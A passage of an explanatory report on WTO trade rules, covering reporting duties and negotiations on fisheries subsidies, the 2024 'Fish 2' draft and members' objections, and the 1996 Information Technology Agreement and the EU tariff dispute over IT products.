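The South Centre's objection to penalties is persuasive in the case of small administrations, because a penalty does not produce records that nobody has kept. It is weaker for large ones such as India's, which opposed the penalties and whose overdue reports the subsidies committee was reviewing in October 2026. Applying a penalty only to members above a certain share of world trade would address much of the objection, but those members are also the ones best able to block it.

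Members have so far agreed only to measure the problem better. In November 2026 the Council for Trade in Goods asked the secretariat for a yearly analysis of submission rates and timeliness across 92 reporting requirements, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). The subsidies committee also plans a webinar in early 2027 on using artificial intelligence tools to prepare reports. Neither step addresses incomplete reports. CAREC's *WTO Notification Requirements*, a set of training slides from a Central Asian economic programme, explains that only the members themselves can judge the quality and completeness of reports. In the second phase of the fisheries talks, negotiators are trying to put pressure on members by making reporting a condition for some exemptions.

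### What Article 8 adds for fishing

The 2022 Agreement uses the same system, with extra duties set out in Article 8. A general report has to show how a subsidy affects trade, but fisheries officials also need to know how it affects fish.

| Information | Strength of the duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fishing that each subsidy supports | Required | With the regular Article 25 report |
| Stock status, conservation measures, fleet capacity, names of subsidised vessels, and catch | "To the extent possible" | With the regular Article 25 report |
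| Vessels and operators that the member has found to be IUU fishing | Required | Every year |
| Measures that carry out the agreement, including the three bans | Required | Within a year of entry into force |
| Description of the fisheries regime and its laws | Required | Within a year of entry into force |
| Regional bodies to which the member belongs, with their rules and IUU lists | Required | On entry into force |

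The least developed countries, and developing countries with no more than 0.8% of the world's marine catch, may provide the extra details on subsidies every four years. No member has to disclose confidential information.

The vessel names would be the most useful item for enforcement. If B published the names of the boats it subsidises, then as soon as C caught the trawler, it would know that B had to stop subsidising it. Without the names, C may not know which government to inform. But the duty to report them is weak, and a government could argue that the names are confidential.

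Appleton compared five reporting proposals that members had made by late 2017 and found that only one asked for vessel names. Stock status, fleet capacity and conservation measures had the most support. The United States wanted governments to provide all the items in its proposal "to the extent possible". That phrase now qualifies most of the list. A year later, the United States asked for penalties against members that did not meet their existing duties.

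### The first year of fisheries reports

The Committee on Fisheries Subsidies, open to every WTO member, oversees these duties. It must meet at least twice a year, examine the reports at least every two years, and review each year how the agreement is working. It held its first regular meeting on 1 May 2026. By then, 12 members had reported which regional bodies they belong to, according to the WTO's *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting* (2026), although these reports had been due since the previous September.

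The WTO reported that 28 members had sent in 78 notifications of all kinds by the second meeting, on 29 October. The agreement then bound about 124 members, so roughly 23% had filed something. The share rises to about 29% if the EU, whose acceptance covers 27 countries, is counted as one member in both figures. The number had more than doubled in six months, which is decent progress, but most members had still sent nothing six weeks after the one-year deadline.

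The committee reviewed 34 of the notifications, from 20 members. Seventeen members, including all five of the largest subsidisers, had reported on regional bodies, which is the easiest duty because the information is mostly public and a web link is enough. Eleven, including China but none of the other four largest subsidisers, had sent lists of vessels and operators they had found to be IUU fishing. The committee reviewed the fisheries regimes and implementing measures of only Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland, though the 44 notifications still awaiting review may cover those of other members.

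None of this yet shows whether governments will meet the most important duty, which is to include the new details about subsidies in their regular Article 25 reports. The next full report is due on 30 June 2027. If governments file it at the same rate as their reports on general subsidies, the committee will still lack information on a large part of the world's fishing support when members decide whether to let the agreement expire.

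Some complaints about the reporting system are fair. *What the WTO's deal to curb fisheries subsidies means* (2025), written by researchers for The Jakarta Post, objects that the agreement has no detailed guidelines for reporting. More than a year later, the committee was still discussing draft templates, so governments had to prepare their first reports without an agreed form. After India accepted the agreement, an official statement there stressed the need for reliable data, better reporting systems and help for developing countries (IANS, *Experts deliberate on WTO fisheries subsidies pact, implementation challenges*, 2026). The South Centre goes further, arguing that the reporting duties fall disproportionately on countries with little capacity to monitor fishing, while helping large subsidisers to justify their payments. The four-year interval answers part of that criticism, but the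 yearly IUU lists and the one-year deadlines apply to everybody.

### What outside estimates can replace

Economists can estimate fishing subsidies without WTO reports. Their estimates often differ from the reported figures because the two measure different things, as an OECD diagram reproduced by Appleton shows. The WTO definition is the narrowest. The OECD's budget measure adds management, research, enforcement, access agreements and infrastructure. A wider OECD measure also includes price support, and the broadest definitions count hidden benefits such as free fishing rights.

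Suppose a government spends 40 million dollars on fuel grants for fishing boats, 30 million on patrols and stock surveys, and 10 million on access to another country's waters. Its import tariff also raises its fishers' income by 15 million. The government must report the fuel grants to the WTO, and lawyers could argue about whether it must also report some of the rest. The total would be 80 million by the OECD's budget measure and 95 million by its wider measure. An outside total can therefore be more than twice the reported one even if the government has hidden nothing.

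This also makes it hard to check the usual estimate of 35.4 billion dollars a year against official figures. Most members have not filed their latest report, and those that have need not include general fuel tax exemptions. The OECD's data are also incomplete. In 2017 the OECD covered 31 countries and planned to expand to 37, which together landed just over half of the world's catch.

Outside researchers have one advantage, which is that a few countries provide most of the harmful subsidies. The researchers in The Jakarta Post found in earlier work that ten countries provide 64% of them. A team that studies those ten countries' budgets closely can thus learn more about the pressure on fish than the WTO would from nil reports by fifty small members.

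The FAO could supply much of the other information that Article 8 requests. When Appleton wrote, it published catch figures for about 230 countries and territories, and its stock data covered species making up 70–80% of the marine catch by volume. Only about 70 countries reported fleet statistics to it. The FAO also hires national experts to write fisheries profiles of about 170 countries. Appleton suggests that these experts could collect subsidy data too, or that the WTO could hire its own, if governments agreed.

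Even good estimates could not serve the legal purpose of a notification. A national total does not identify the law behind a subsidy or the boats that receive it, and C would need both to bring a case over the trawler. Governments also have no duty to respond to an economist, but they must answer another member's written questions. A small country without the staff to search foreign budgets could therefore use published research to decide what to ask.

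## The unfinished rules on subsidies that enlarge fishing fleets

The 2022 Agreement leaves most fishing subsidies alone. Tipping and Irschlinger (2026), in *Examining Key Steps in "Fish 2" negotiations*, point out that a government can still subsidise fishing in its own waters, in another country's waters or in areas that a regional body manages. It has to stop only if someone has recognised the stock as overfished or found the vessel fishing illegally. A government could therefore buy its fishers fifty new trawlers and pay for their fuel until the stock collapsed, as long as neither finding had been made.

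Ministers left subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing for further talks, although the UN target on fishing subsidies also covers them. On its overview page, the WTO nevertheless calls that target the first Sustainable Development Goal target to be "fully met".

### The draft of November 2024

Einar Gunnarsson of Iceland, who chaired the second phase until 2025, issued the latest draft on 29 November 2024, as document TN/RL/W/285. Third World Network quotes it almost clause by clause. Its main rule forbids subsidies that contribute to overcapacity or overfishing, and it lists eight kinds that count as doing so:

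- building, buying, modernising or maintaining vessels
- machines and equipment for vessels, including engines, gear and fish-finders
- fuel, ice and bait
- crew, social charges and insurance
- income support, except for subsistence during seasonal closures
- price support for the catch
- support at sea
- operating losses

A government that challenged a fuel grant would not have to prove that the grant had enlarged a fleet. The word "include" before the list means that governments could also challenge subsidies not on the list, but they would presumably have to prove that those subsidies had this effect.

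The management exemption undoes much of this. A member may keep any of the eight if it "demonstrates that measures are implemented" to maintain the stocks at a biologically sustainable level. It must report its conservation measures, the state of the stocks, the catch and fleet capacity. Tipping and Irschlinger note that the exemption's wording, already in the 2021 draft, contains no obligation of result. A government must show that it has measures and, if it is in the stricter of two tiers, explain why they can reasonably be expected to work, but it does not have to show that the stock is healthy.

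The stricter tier covers developed members, the ten largest subsidisers, members that fish far from home, and developing countries that volunteer to give up their special treatment. They must report a new subsidy programme within six months. Other members can include new programmes in their regular subsidy reports, which are due every two years.

The ranking of the ten largest subsidizers uses the amounts that members themselves report. It matters only for developing countries, because developed members are in the stricter tier however much they spend. A developing country could therefore stay out of the top ten by reporting too little. The WTO secretariat would publish the list but could only ask for technical clarifications. But a government that reports nothing could not use the management exemption at all, which is a better incentive to report than any in the existing rules.

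A separate clause covers subsidies that depend on distant-water fishing, meaning fishing beyond the subsidising country's own waters. Members must refrain from these subsidies "to the greatest extent possible", and a member that pays them anyway must show that management measures are in place. A fuel grant open to the whole fleet does not depend on distant-water fishing, so it falls under the main rule, even if half the boats fish off another continent all year.

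Developing countries have four exemptions from the main ban:

| Who or what | Exemption | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | All eight kinds of subsidy | Until some years after they leave that category |
| Developing countries with no more than 0.8% of the world's marine catch | All eight kinds | Until the share exceeds 0.8% for three years running |
| Other developing countries | Fishing in their own EEZ and under regional bodies | Ten years |
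| Small-scale and artisanal fishing in developing countries | Fishing that is mainly low-income, resource-poor or for livelihood | No limit |

Tipping and Irschlinger give the transition as ten years, the figure in the previous draft, whereas Third World Network quotes the November text with the number still blank. For two years after the transition, the ban applies but nobody can bring a case. A country may also ask for two extensions of two years each. With a ten-year transition, a country could therefore be shielded from cases for up to 16 years. Each country writes and reports its own definition of artisanal fishing.

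The draft also states that it and the 2022 Agreement together amount to the "comprehensive disciplines" that the expiry clause requires. Adopting it would therefore keep the earlier agreement from expiring and prevent most of the argument about what "comprehensive" means.

### Two countries under the draft

Suppose country D, a developed member and one of the ten largest subsidisers, spends 700 million dollars a year supporting its fleet in four ways.

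| Support | Millions of dollars | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel grants to boats fishing stocks with quotas | 300 | May continue if D reports how the quotas protect the stocks |
| Fuel grants to boats fishing stocks with no limits | 100 | Must end unless D introduces measures |
| Grants tied to fishing off another continent | 100 | May continue only if D shows management measures there |
| Diesel tax exemption open to every industry | 200 | Outside the rules |

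D keeps 500 million dollars of support by doing little more than paperwork. It can also keep the other 200 million if it adopts a quota for the unmanaged stocks and can cite measures by the coastal state or regional body in the distant waters. The rule will have achieved its purpose if D enforces the new quota, but if D only announces it, another member would have to persuade a panel that the measures could not reasonably be expected to work.

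The main ban does not apply to Country E, a developing country with 0.5% of the world's catch. E may pay for industrial trawlers, fuel and crews without showing that it manages the fish stocks, and its share could grow by 60% before it reached the 0.8% threshold. The clause on distant-water fishing and the three bans of the 2022 Agreement still cover E, because the exemptions apply only to the main ban.

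E would face a problem if its share grew. Suppose the rules take effect in 2028 and E's share passes 0.8% in 2037. By the time it has stayed above that level for three years, the ten-year transition will have ended, because it started in 2028 for every country. E would also have had to claim the transition within the first year, when it did not need it. After those three years above 0.8%, E could subsidise only artisanal fishing and well-managed stocks. The rule seems badly designed for the countries it is supposed to help, because it lets them build fleets for a decade and then requires stock assessments at short notice.

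### How the text changed in 2023 and 2024

The overall structure of the rules has hardly changed since 2020, and that of the developing-country exemptions has hardly changed since 2021. The drafts that Tipping and Irschlinger compare show that Gunnarsson instead changed the balance between large subsidisers and developing countries over two years.

| Draft | Stricter tier | Deadline for reporting a subsidy in that tier | Transition for developing countries | Subsidies tied to distant-water fishing |
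|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | An unstated number of the largest subsidisers | Immediate | Seven years, or until 2030 | Banned, perhaps with an exemption |
| December 2023 | The 20 largest | Three months | Blank | Same |
| February 2024, for Abu Dhabi | Developed members, the ten largest, far distant-water fleets and members excluded from special treatment | Six months | Blank | Ban and exemption both in dispute |
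| July 2024 | Same | Six months | Ten years | Restraint "to the greatest extent possible", and a ban unless management is in place |
| November 2024 | Same | Six months | Ten years | Same |

Tipping and Irschlinger describe the trend as a modest tightening for big players and wider exemptions for developing countries. That is fair compared with 2022, when every member faced the same management test. Since September 2023, the trend has been more mixed. The stricter tier now requires an explanation of how the measures work, but the deadline has been extended from immediate to six months.

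Two other changes favoured particular groups. The December 2023 and February 2024 drafts would have denied special treatment to developing countries with large fleets fishing far from their own waters. In July 2024 the exclusion became voluntary, so a developing country among the ten largest subsidisers could claim the ten years for fishing in its own waters. The artisanal exemption, which in 2023 applied only within either 12 or 24 nautical miles of shore, no longer has a distance limit, but it now excludes "industrialized" fishing.

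### From Abu Dhabi to the Fish Weeks

Ministers had asked for recommendations in time for their conference in Abu Dhabi in February 2024. Members came close to consensus there, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *3 core elements could help improve historic fishing deal* (2026), but could not agree on the number and extent of the exemptions. Dialogue Earth reported that a compromise text acceptable to most members was circulating towards the end of the conference. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, singled out India and complained that "a handful of countries – sometimes just one" had blocked deals that were within reach.

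Gunnarsson tried again with the November draft, which he hoped the General Council would adopt on 16 and 17 December 2024, but the Council did not adopt it. According to SeafoodSource, India blocked a deal that year.

Opposition grew in 2025. The United States had supported the text, and the November draft included, as a point still open, a duty the United States wanted: to report vessels suspected of using forced labour. But in early July it came out against the two tiers, as Saving Seafood (2025) reported. At a meeting on 14 July, India, the United States and several other members opposed the draft, and Gunnarsson announced that he would step down before the summer break, according to Third World Network. *Calling for a different approach on 'Fish 2,' U.S. rules out deal* (Spiegelman, 2025) reports that on 30 September the United States refused to consider the draft even as a basis for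 talks and asked members to "pause" and "reflect".

Ministers agreed at Yaoundé in March 2026 to continue negotiating and to aim for recommendations to their next conference, expected in 2028, according to Freight News' *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues*. IISD counted this among the meeting's small but significant results. The decision keeps the talks going, but it repeats the instruction ministers gave in 2022 with a later date.

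The new chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, restarted the talks in the autumn with "Fish Weeks", rounds of discussion without a negotiating text. Officials came from capitals for the November round, where Sri Lanka and Norway ran a practical session on how the proposed rules would work. Trade β Blog reported that Ramsammy predicted subsidies for distant-water fishing would take up much of the negotiations in 2027.

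On 30 November he told members that they were better placed than at the start of the year and that he wanted to begin work on a text as early as possible in 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Director-General, said at the same meeting that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area. Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, had been blunter about the WTO's talks as a whole in October, when he asked himself whether he was optimistic and answered "If I'm honest, not really", according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

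Brainstorming may well help delegations understand each other, but Ramsammy still has the problem Gunnarsson had and must now also find a text that the United States will agree to discuss.

### India's case

India wants a 25-year transition and rules that fall hardest on the countries that subsidise most per fisher. Its best argument is that the management exemption would let rich countries keep subsidising while poorer ones had to stop. A country with a few large, well-studied stocks can easily produce the report the exemption requires. A country with a long coast, many species and very many small boats may manage its fisheries just as well but be unable to prove it.

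India adds that rich countries expanded their fleets with subsidies before any rules existed. It wants the text based on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in climate agreements that countries that did more of the damage carry more of the burden. It also asked the chair to extend the rules to fuel tax breaks open to all industries, but he did not.

The last complaint is the easiest to verify. The only reason the draft doesn't cover country D's 200-million-dollar diesel exemption is that the exemption is not a specific subsidy, which is unrelated to its effect on fish.

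The shares of fishers and catch that Sengupta quotes imply that the average Indian fisher lands about a seventh as much as the average fisher elsewhere, so part of the wide gap in subsidies per fisher reflects the difference between small boats and trawlers. Comparing subsidies per fisher supports India's claim that its payments are livelihood support, but it is a poor measure of the pressure on fish stocks.

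Past responsibility is also a weaker argument in fisheries than in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, whereas many fish stocks can recover once fishing eases. But the fleets that past subsidies paid for remain, and a ban on new vessel subsidies would preserve the advantage of the countries that have them.

The draft already gives India much of what it says it needs. It would permanently exempt artisanal fishing, under a definition that India writes. The dispute over 25 years instead of a possible 16 is therefore mostly about larger, mechanised boats. SeafoodSource quotes Xuefei Shi, a researcher affiliated with Norway's Chr. Michelsen Institute, who notes that India and Indonesia both have industrial fleets. Shi also argues that small-scale fishing adds substantially to overfishing, so governments should protect the fishers rather than the size of the fleet.

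### The American and Indonesian objections

The United States now opposes any preferential treatment for developing countries in the deal. A serious argument for this position is that a subsidised boat catches the same fish whatever its government's income, and exemptions this wide could leave a large part of world fishing outside the rules. Indonesia is the second-largest fishing nation, and Arie Prabawa, a fisheries consultant there, told SeafoodSource that small-scale fishing lands roughly 80% of the country's catch. If Indonesia defined "artisanal" to cover all of that fishing, its subsidies for it would be permanently exempt.

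But the American position rules out more than wide exemptions. Every mandate since 2005 has made special treatment an integral part of the talks, and members, including the United States, adopted those mandates by consensus. A narrower demand, such as a common definition of artisanal fishing or a limit on boat length, would address the same concern without reopening the mandate. Rejecting two tiers would also spare the United States, one of the five largest subsidisers, from the stricter tier.

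It is unclear how much Washington cares either way. A Geneva analyst told SeafoodSource that American indifference might be the deeper problem, and that the US delegation had sounded unenthusiastic even before Donald Trump's second term. If the analyst is right, offering concessions is unlikely to win American support.

At Yaoundé, Indonesia said that WTO rules on fishing subsidies could conflict with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives coastal states sovereign rights over the fish in their EEZs (Kanth 2026, *MC14*). It complained that coastal states pay for patrols and conservation while distant fleets cause much of the pressure on fish stocks. It also feared that WTO panels might read the rules in ways that expose lawful coastal measures to challenge, and it threatened to go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea if that happened.

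The statement is aimed partly at the 2022 Agreement, but there the worry looks exaggerated, because that agreement leaves findings in Indonesia's waters to Indonesia and doesn't limit its powers to arrest foreign vessels. The worry is better founded for the second-phase draft. Under the management exemption, a subsidy is legal only if the government shows that its measures are sufficient, so a WTO panel could end up judging how Indonesia manages its own stocks. If Indonesia lost, it would have to give up the subsidy, but it could still set quotas and license boats. A clause telling panels not to rule on a coastal state's rights under the Convention might answer most of the objection, provided the stated objection is Indonesia's real one.

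Antara, Indonesia's news agency, reports that the government wants to reconcile the 2022 Agreement with a 2016 law on protecting and empowering fishers. Prabawa estimates that fuel subsidies equal 60 to 70% of Indonesian fishers' operating costs. That sounds more like the share spent on fuel itself, but removing the subsidies would hurt fishers in either case. Hollie Booth, a research fellow at Oxford and Bangor, and colleagues in Indonesia suggest moving the money from free gillnets and uncapped fuel subsidies to selective gear, vessel buybacks and payments for sustainable fishing. Their proposal addresses the livelihoods of small-scale fishers more directly than a legal exemption would, although a buyback helps only if the owner doesn't spend the money on another boat.

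### Who else is content to wait

Hopewell's *Efforts to secure landmark WTO fisheries subsidies agreement blocked* (2026), an article in *Marine Policy*, identifies these three governments as the ones holding up the deal. "Just a handful of states are blocking an agreement supported by the vast majority", Hopewell told Mongabay in *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026).

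This fits the public record of the past two years, though several unnamed members also opposed the draft in July 2025. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a text has no reason to say so while India and the United States are already objecting. Support among the silent majority is therefore easy to overestimate, and nobody will know how large it is until the holdouts change their positions.

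Hopewell's earlier work had treated China as the main obstacle. But at Abu Dhabi, an observer told Dialogue Earth that China was ready to give up its special treatment for this agreement and accept wording on distant-water subsidies. Shi's explanation is that China has been shrinking its domestic fleet for some years, which an international deal would help it do, while its distant-water fleet is getting newer and more capable vessels. China could meet the likely demands by cutting subsidies for boats it wants to retire anyway, so its support for the draft is poor evidence that the draft is strong.

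The EU's position is similar in one respect. It has quotas and stock assessments for much of its fishing at home, and it buys access to other countries' waters for its fleet. The draft would require an annual list of only the titles and parties of access agreements. The WTO's records could therefore omit the price and how much of it the vessel owners repay.

The amount governments spend on subsidies for distant-water fishing is uncertain. IISD's *World Trade Organization Members* puts harmful distant-water subsidies from five economies at $1.5 billion in 2018, about 7% of the $22.2 billion usually estimated for all capacity-enhancing subsidies that year. The $1.5 billion leaves out subsidies from other economies, and general fuel support is hard to divide between near and distant fishing. Even small subsidies can determine whether a fleet sails. Milko Schvartzman, an Argentine conservation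 specialist, told Dialogue Earth that the Asian vessels that arrive in the South Atlantic each year could not cover the cost of the voyage if governments limited such support.

For many Pacific and African countries, this is the most important part of the deal. The 0.8% rule would exempt most of them from the main ban, so the draft would restrict them little, and they stand to gain if foreign fleets lose their subsidies. CFFA's *To subsidise or not to subsidise, that is not the question* reports that the African Confederation of Professional Organisations of Artisanal Fisheries sees the 2022 Agreement as dealing with a small part of the problem, and support for industrial and distant-water fleets as the larger part.

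Some campaigners would still rather have no deal than this one. PINA's *No WTO deal on fisheries subsidies for Pacific nations, but PANG pleased* (2024) reported that the Pacific Network on Globalisation (PANG) welcomed the failure at Abu Dhabi. In 2026 PANG's deputy coordinator backed Indonesia's legal concerns. PANG fears that coastal states will sign away rights over their fish while the big fleets pass the management test. The worry about the big fleets is reasonable, given the softened clause on distant-water fishing. But without a deal those fleets face no management test, and Shi expects a collapse to strengthen them most.

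### What reform would do to fish stocks

Campaigners often cite a model by the economist Christopher Costello and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the model, ending all capacity-enhancing subsidies raises the weight of fish in the world's seas by about 12.5% by 2050.

The simple open-access model gives a sense of what that number implies. A subsidy of s per unit of effort lowers the stock from c/(pq) to (c − s)/(pq), so removing it multiplies the stock by

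c/(c − s).

For this to equal 1.125, s must be one-ninth of c. A gain of 12.5% is therefore about what one would expect if subsidies covered 11% of the cost of fishing everywhere and no fishery had effective limits. If some governments do enforce limits, the average subsidy in the remaining fisheries would have to be larger for the gain to be the same.

Costello's scenario also goes much further than the November draft, because in it every government ends every such payment. Suppose three copies of the earlier model fishery each receive a subsidy of 200 dollars per unit of effort, against a cost of 500 dollars. An authority enforces a tight limit in the first. The second and third are open to all, and the third belongs to a country that the draft exempts.

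| Stock in tonnes | Managed | Open, not exempt | Open, exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies continue | 75,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 135,000 |
| All subsidies end | 75,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 175,000 |
| Draft applied as intended | 75,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 155,000 |
| Draft applied, but the second country's quota exists only on paper | 75,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 135,000 |

The draft achieves half of the possible gain if governments apply it honestly, and none if a quota that exists only on paper passes the management test. The even split between the three fisheries is invented, and the subsidy is much larger relative to costs than in the 12.5% calculation, so only the order of the rows carries over to real fisheries, not the tonnages. The outcome depends more on how much fishing the exemptions cover, and on whether anyone checks the management behind them, than on the list of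 eight banned subsidies, which members now hardly dispute.

These are also end points that would be reached slowly. Owners who have already paid for a boat will keep fishing as long as the catch covers fuel and wages, so the fleet shrinks only as boats wear out. If the second-phase rules took effect in 2030 with a ten-year transition, some of the largest developing-country fleets could still be receiving new subsidized engines in 2039.

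## Tariff deals among the main traders and the 1996 Information Technology Agreement

New rules on fishing subsidies need the consent of every member, and a few governments have used that requirement to delay them. For tariffs, a group of governments that accounts for most of the world's trade in a product can agree to remove tariffs on it, and members outside the group have almost no say. The main example is the 1996 Information Technology Agreement (ITA), whose participants abolished their tariffs on computers, chips and telecommunications equipment. It later served as a model for the talks on environmental goods.

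### How a group avoids the need for consensus

Every WTO member has a schedule that lists the highest tariff it may charge on each product. The schedules are part of the GATT, so a member that charges more than its listed rate breaks the treaty. A member that wants to lower its listed rates sends the proposed changes to the other members, and the WTO certifies them after a three-month review, according to the WTO's *European Communities and its Member States* (2010), a panel ruling on EU tariffs. Other members have little reason to object, because the changes lower the tax on their exports.

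In a critical-mass deal, several members agree on a list of products, and each sets its tariffs on them to zero in its own schedule. They need not add anything to Annex 4, so no outsider can veto the deal. The MFN rule extends the zero rate to goods from all 166 members. If a participant starts charging duty again, even a member outside the deal can bring a dispute, because each member owes its schedule commitments to the whole membership.

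### What outsiders gain

To limit free-riding by outsiders, the ITA's founders insisted that the deal cover about 90% of world trade in the products before it took effect, according to workshop slides from APEC, the forum for Asia-Pacific economies.

Suppose countries trade $1,000 billion of a product each year, and all of them charge a 5% tariff on it. Assume also that countries outside the deal account for the same share of the world's exports of the product as of its imports. If participants account for 90% of the trade, they import $900 billion of the product, a tenth of it from outsiders.

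| Billions of dollars | 90% coverage | 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' imports | 900 | 600 |
| Part supplied by outsiders | 90 | 240 |
| Duty that participants give up | 45 | 30 |
| Part of that duty saved on outsiders' goods | 4.5 | 12 |

At 90% coverage, a tenth of the duty that participants give up is on goods from countries that offer nothing in return. At 60%, it is 40%. In general, if participants cover a share s of trade worth M, and the tariff is t, outsiders' goods escape duty of

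tMs(1 − s).

The amount outsiders save depends on the assumption that their shares of world imports and exports are equal. If outsiders buy only 10% of the world's imports but supply 30% of its exports, participants import 270 billion dollars' worth from them and give up 13.5 billion in duty. Participants then cover 80% of the trade, counting imports and exports together. With equal shares, the same coverage would save outsiders only 8 billion. Free riding can therefore be large even when coverage is high, if one big exporter stays out.

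A government that extends a tariff cut to a country outside the deal loses bargaining power, because it could have traded the cut for access to that country's market. The duty it gives up is not a loss to its own country in the ordinary sense, since its consumers and firms pay less for imports.

The threshold also determines who can stop a deal. Under a 90% rule, only a trader with more than a tenth of the trade can do so alone.

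### The Singapore declaration

Ministers from 14 governments, counting the EU as one, adopted the ITA in Singapore on 13 December 1996. Its text, the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), records that they already accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in these products. The agreement was to take effect if participants representing "approximately 90 per cent" of that trade had accepted it by 1 April 1997. The WTO secretariat would calculate the share, but the participants would decide whether the condition was met and could go ahead if the share fell somewhat short.

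The participants reached the threshold with a few days to spare. *IT Accord Tariff Cuts to Begin 1 July* (Raghavan, 1997) reports that 39 countries with 92.5% of the trade agreed on 26 March 1997 to start the tariff cuts. They had approved one another's schedules by consensus, so each still had a veto within the group, but a country that was not ready could not hold up the rest. Panama and Poland had wanted to join but could not finish negotiating their schedules in time, and the others went ahead without them.

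Each participant had to cut its tariffs to zero in four equal steps, on 1 July 1997 and at the start of 1998, 1999 and 2000. A duty of 14% would fall to 10.5%, 7%, 3.5% and then zero. Raghavan reports that a few developing countries had until 2005. The extra time is the ITA's only real concession to them, and it is far simpler than the exemptions in the fisheries drafts. A developing country that disliked the terms could stay out and still export duty-free.

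### One list by code and one by description

Customs services classify goods by Harmonized System (HS) codes, whose first six digits are the same worldwide. The ITA's first list, Attachment A, consists of such codes and covers integrated circuits, computers, hard disks, optical fibre cables and many of the machines that make chips. Some entries cover only part of a code. For example, the list includes only cash machines from one group of office machines. The list also includes solar cells and panels, because customs services class them as semiconductor devices.

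The codes change slowly, and in 1996 several new products had no code of their own. The drafters therefore added Attachment B, which describes 13 products in words and covers them "wherever they are classified". This prevents a country from starting to charge duty on a covered product by moving it to a different code.

But descriptions also go out of date. Attachment B covers pagers, cathode ray tube monitors and Zip drive cartridges. It covers flat screens "for" other products in the agreement, which made sense when a screen belonged to either a computer or a television. It defines a set-top box as a device with a modem for internet access and a function of "interactive information exchange", and does not mention recording.

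Participants were supposed to discuss by September 1997 any differences in how they classified these goods. The WTO's *Members seek to broaden ITA participation, examine links with AI and e-commerce* reports that they were taking initial steps on 22 products in May 2025. By November 2026 they hoped to settle the less controversial products soon and were leaving the rest to a meeting of experts, according to the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026).

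### Why the main traders agreed

Trade in information technology products was concentrated, and the 14 founders needed only about another tenth of it to reach the threshold, so they could seek support from a few more traders instead of the whole membership.

In December 1997 the Irish government told its parliament that the Information Technology Agreement had been "driven by industry itself" (Oireachtas, 1997). The EU had previously protected its high-tech firms with duties of up to 14% on selected products. Conconi and Howse (2012), in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products*, give two reasons for its change of mind. It wanted cheaper inputs for a fast-growing industry, and in 1995 it had admitted Finland and Sweden, whose telecommunications companies depended on exports. Both countries had lower tariffs than the EU and could keep them for only 12 months after joining, so they had an urgent reason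 to push for lower tariffs across the EU.

Supply chains that cross several borders made even small tariffs costly. If a chip is taxed at 5% when it enters one country, again as part of a circuit board and a third time inside a computer, the three duties can add almost 16% to its cost. A firm with factories in several countries therefore gains more from zero tariffs than one that makes everything at home.

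The cuts were also easier than they look. Some governments had already offered part of them in the trade round that created the WTO, as the declaration acknowledges. The EU, protecting Dutch and French television makers, also insisted on excluding as many consumer goods as it could, including televisions and video cameras. Leaving out the products that a major participant most wanted to protect helped the founders agree on ambitious cuts for the rest. But it also meant that the agreement treated computers and consumer electronics as separate categories shortly before manufacturers began to combine them.

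### How much trade the agreement created

Trade in the covered products grew from 1.2 trillion dollars in 1996 to 4 trillion in 2008, according to press figures that Conconi and Howse cite. The starting figure is uncertain, since a summary of the WTO's *The road to the Information Technology Agreement* (2012) values the sector at 500 billion dollars a year and the Irish government put it at nearly 600 billion. The estimates probably don't all measure the same thing.

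Whichever figure is right, tariff cuts can explain only part of the growth. Suppose every importer had charged 14% before the agreement. Conconi and Howse cite an estimate that when one country's televisions and monitors become 1% cheaper than another's, their relative sales rise by about 2.3%. If total imports responded as strongly, abolishing the duty would have raised trade by a factor of

1.14^2.34 ≈ 1.36,

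or 36%, whereas trade rose by more than 230% on their figures. The 14% was the EU's top rate and not typical, so the true effect of the cuts may be smaller still, although parts that cross several borders would push it up. Falling chip prices and the spread of the internet would have increased the trade in any case.

Conconi and Howse also cite work by Feenstra and colleagues as evidence that lower tariffs on IT products raised productivity growth. Their footnote describes a narrower result: tariff cuts and better terms of trade (cheaper imports relative to exports) accounted for part of the *apparent* speed-up in American productivity after 1995. Cheaper imports made the United States richer without necessarily making its firms more inventive.

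Their argument about certainty is more convincing. A firm that spends years developing a product needs to know what tariff the finished product will face. A zero tariff in a WTO schedule gives it that assurance, provided the firm can tell whether the tariff applies to the new product and believes that governments will respect it.

### The monitor that was also a television

In the 2000s the EU began to classify some flat screens, set-top boxes and multifunction printers as consumer goods. A March 2005 rule, for example, treated certain LCD screens as televisions if they could show video from a source other than a computer. Duties on the three kinds of product ranged from 3% to 14%. The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a case in 2008.

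The EU argued that its promise of duty-free treatment covered only the technology of 1996. It said it could reclassify any product that later acquired the functions of a dutiable one, for example if a set-top box could record programmes. It added that anyone who wanted the ITA to cover such products should negotiate an update to the list. Susan Schwab, then the US Trade Representative, replied that very few IT products would qualify on that reading.

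The panel ruled against the EU in August 2010, though the United States failed to prove its claim for one of the tariff codes. The decision rested on the wording of the EU's schedule, in which the EU promised zero duty on the described products wherever they were classified. Unless the schedule set a condition, the EU could not charge duty on a product that fitted the description merely because it had gained another function. It could not treat a printer that works with a computer as a photocopier for tariff purposes, even if copying was the printer's main function. The panel accepted that added functions might sometimes change a product enough to justify a new classification, but it did not accept that this had happened here.

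According to Conconi and Howse, EU imports of the affected products were worth about 11 billion dollars a year, and the duties raised about 300 million euros, or 3 to 4% of the imports' value. The duty on most of the goods was evidently far below 14%, and some screens entered duty-free under a temporary suspension. The panel still held that the EU had broken its commitment, because its rules allowed duties on goods that should have been guaranteed duty-free entry.

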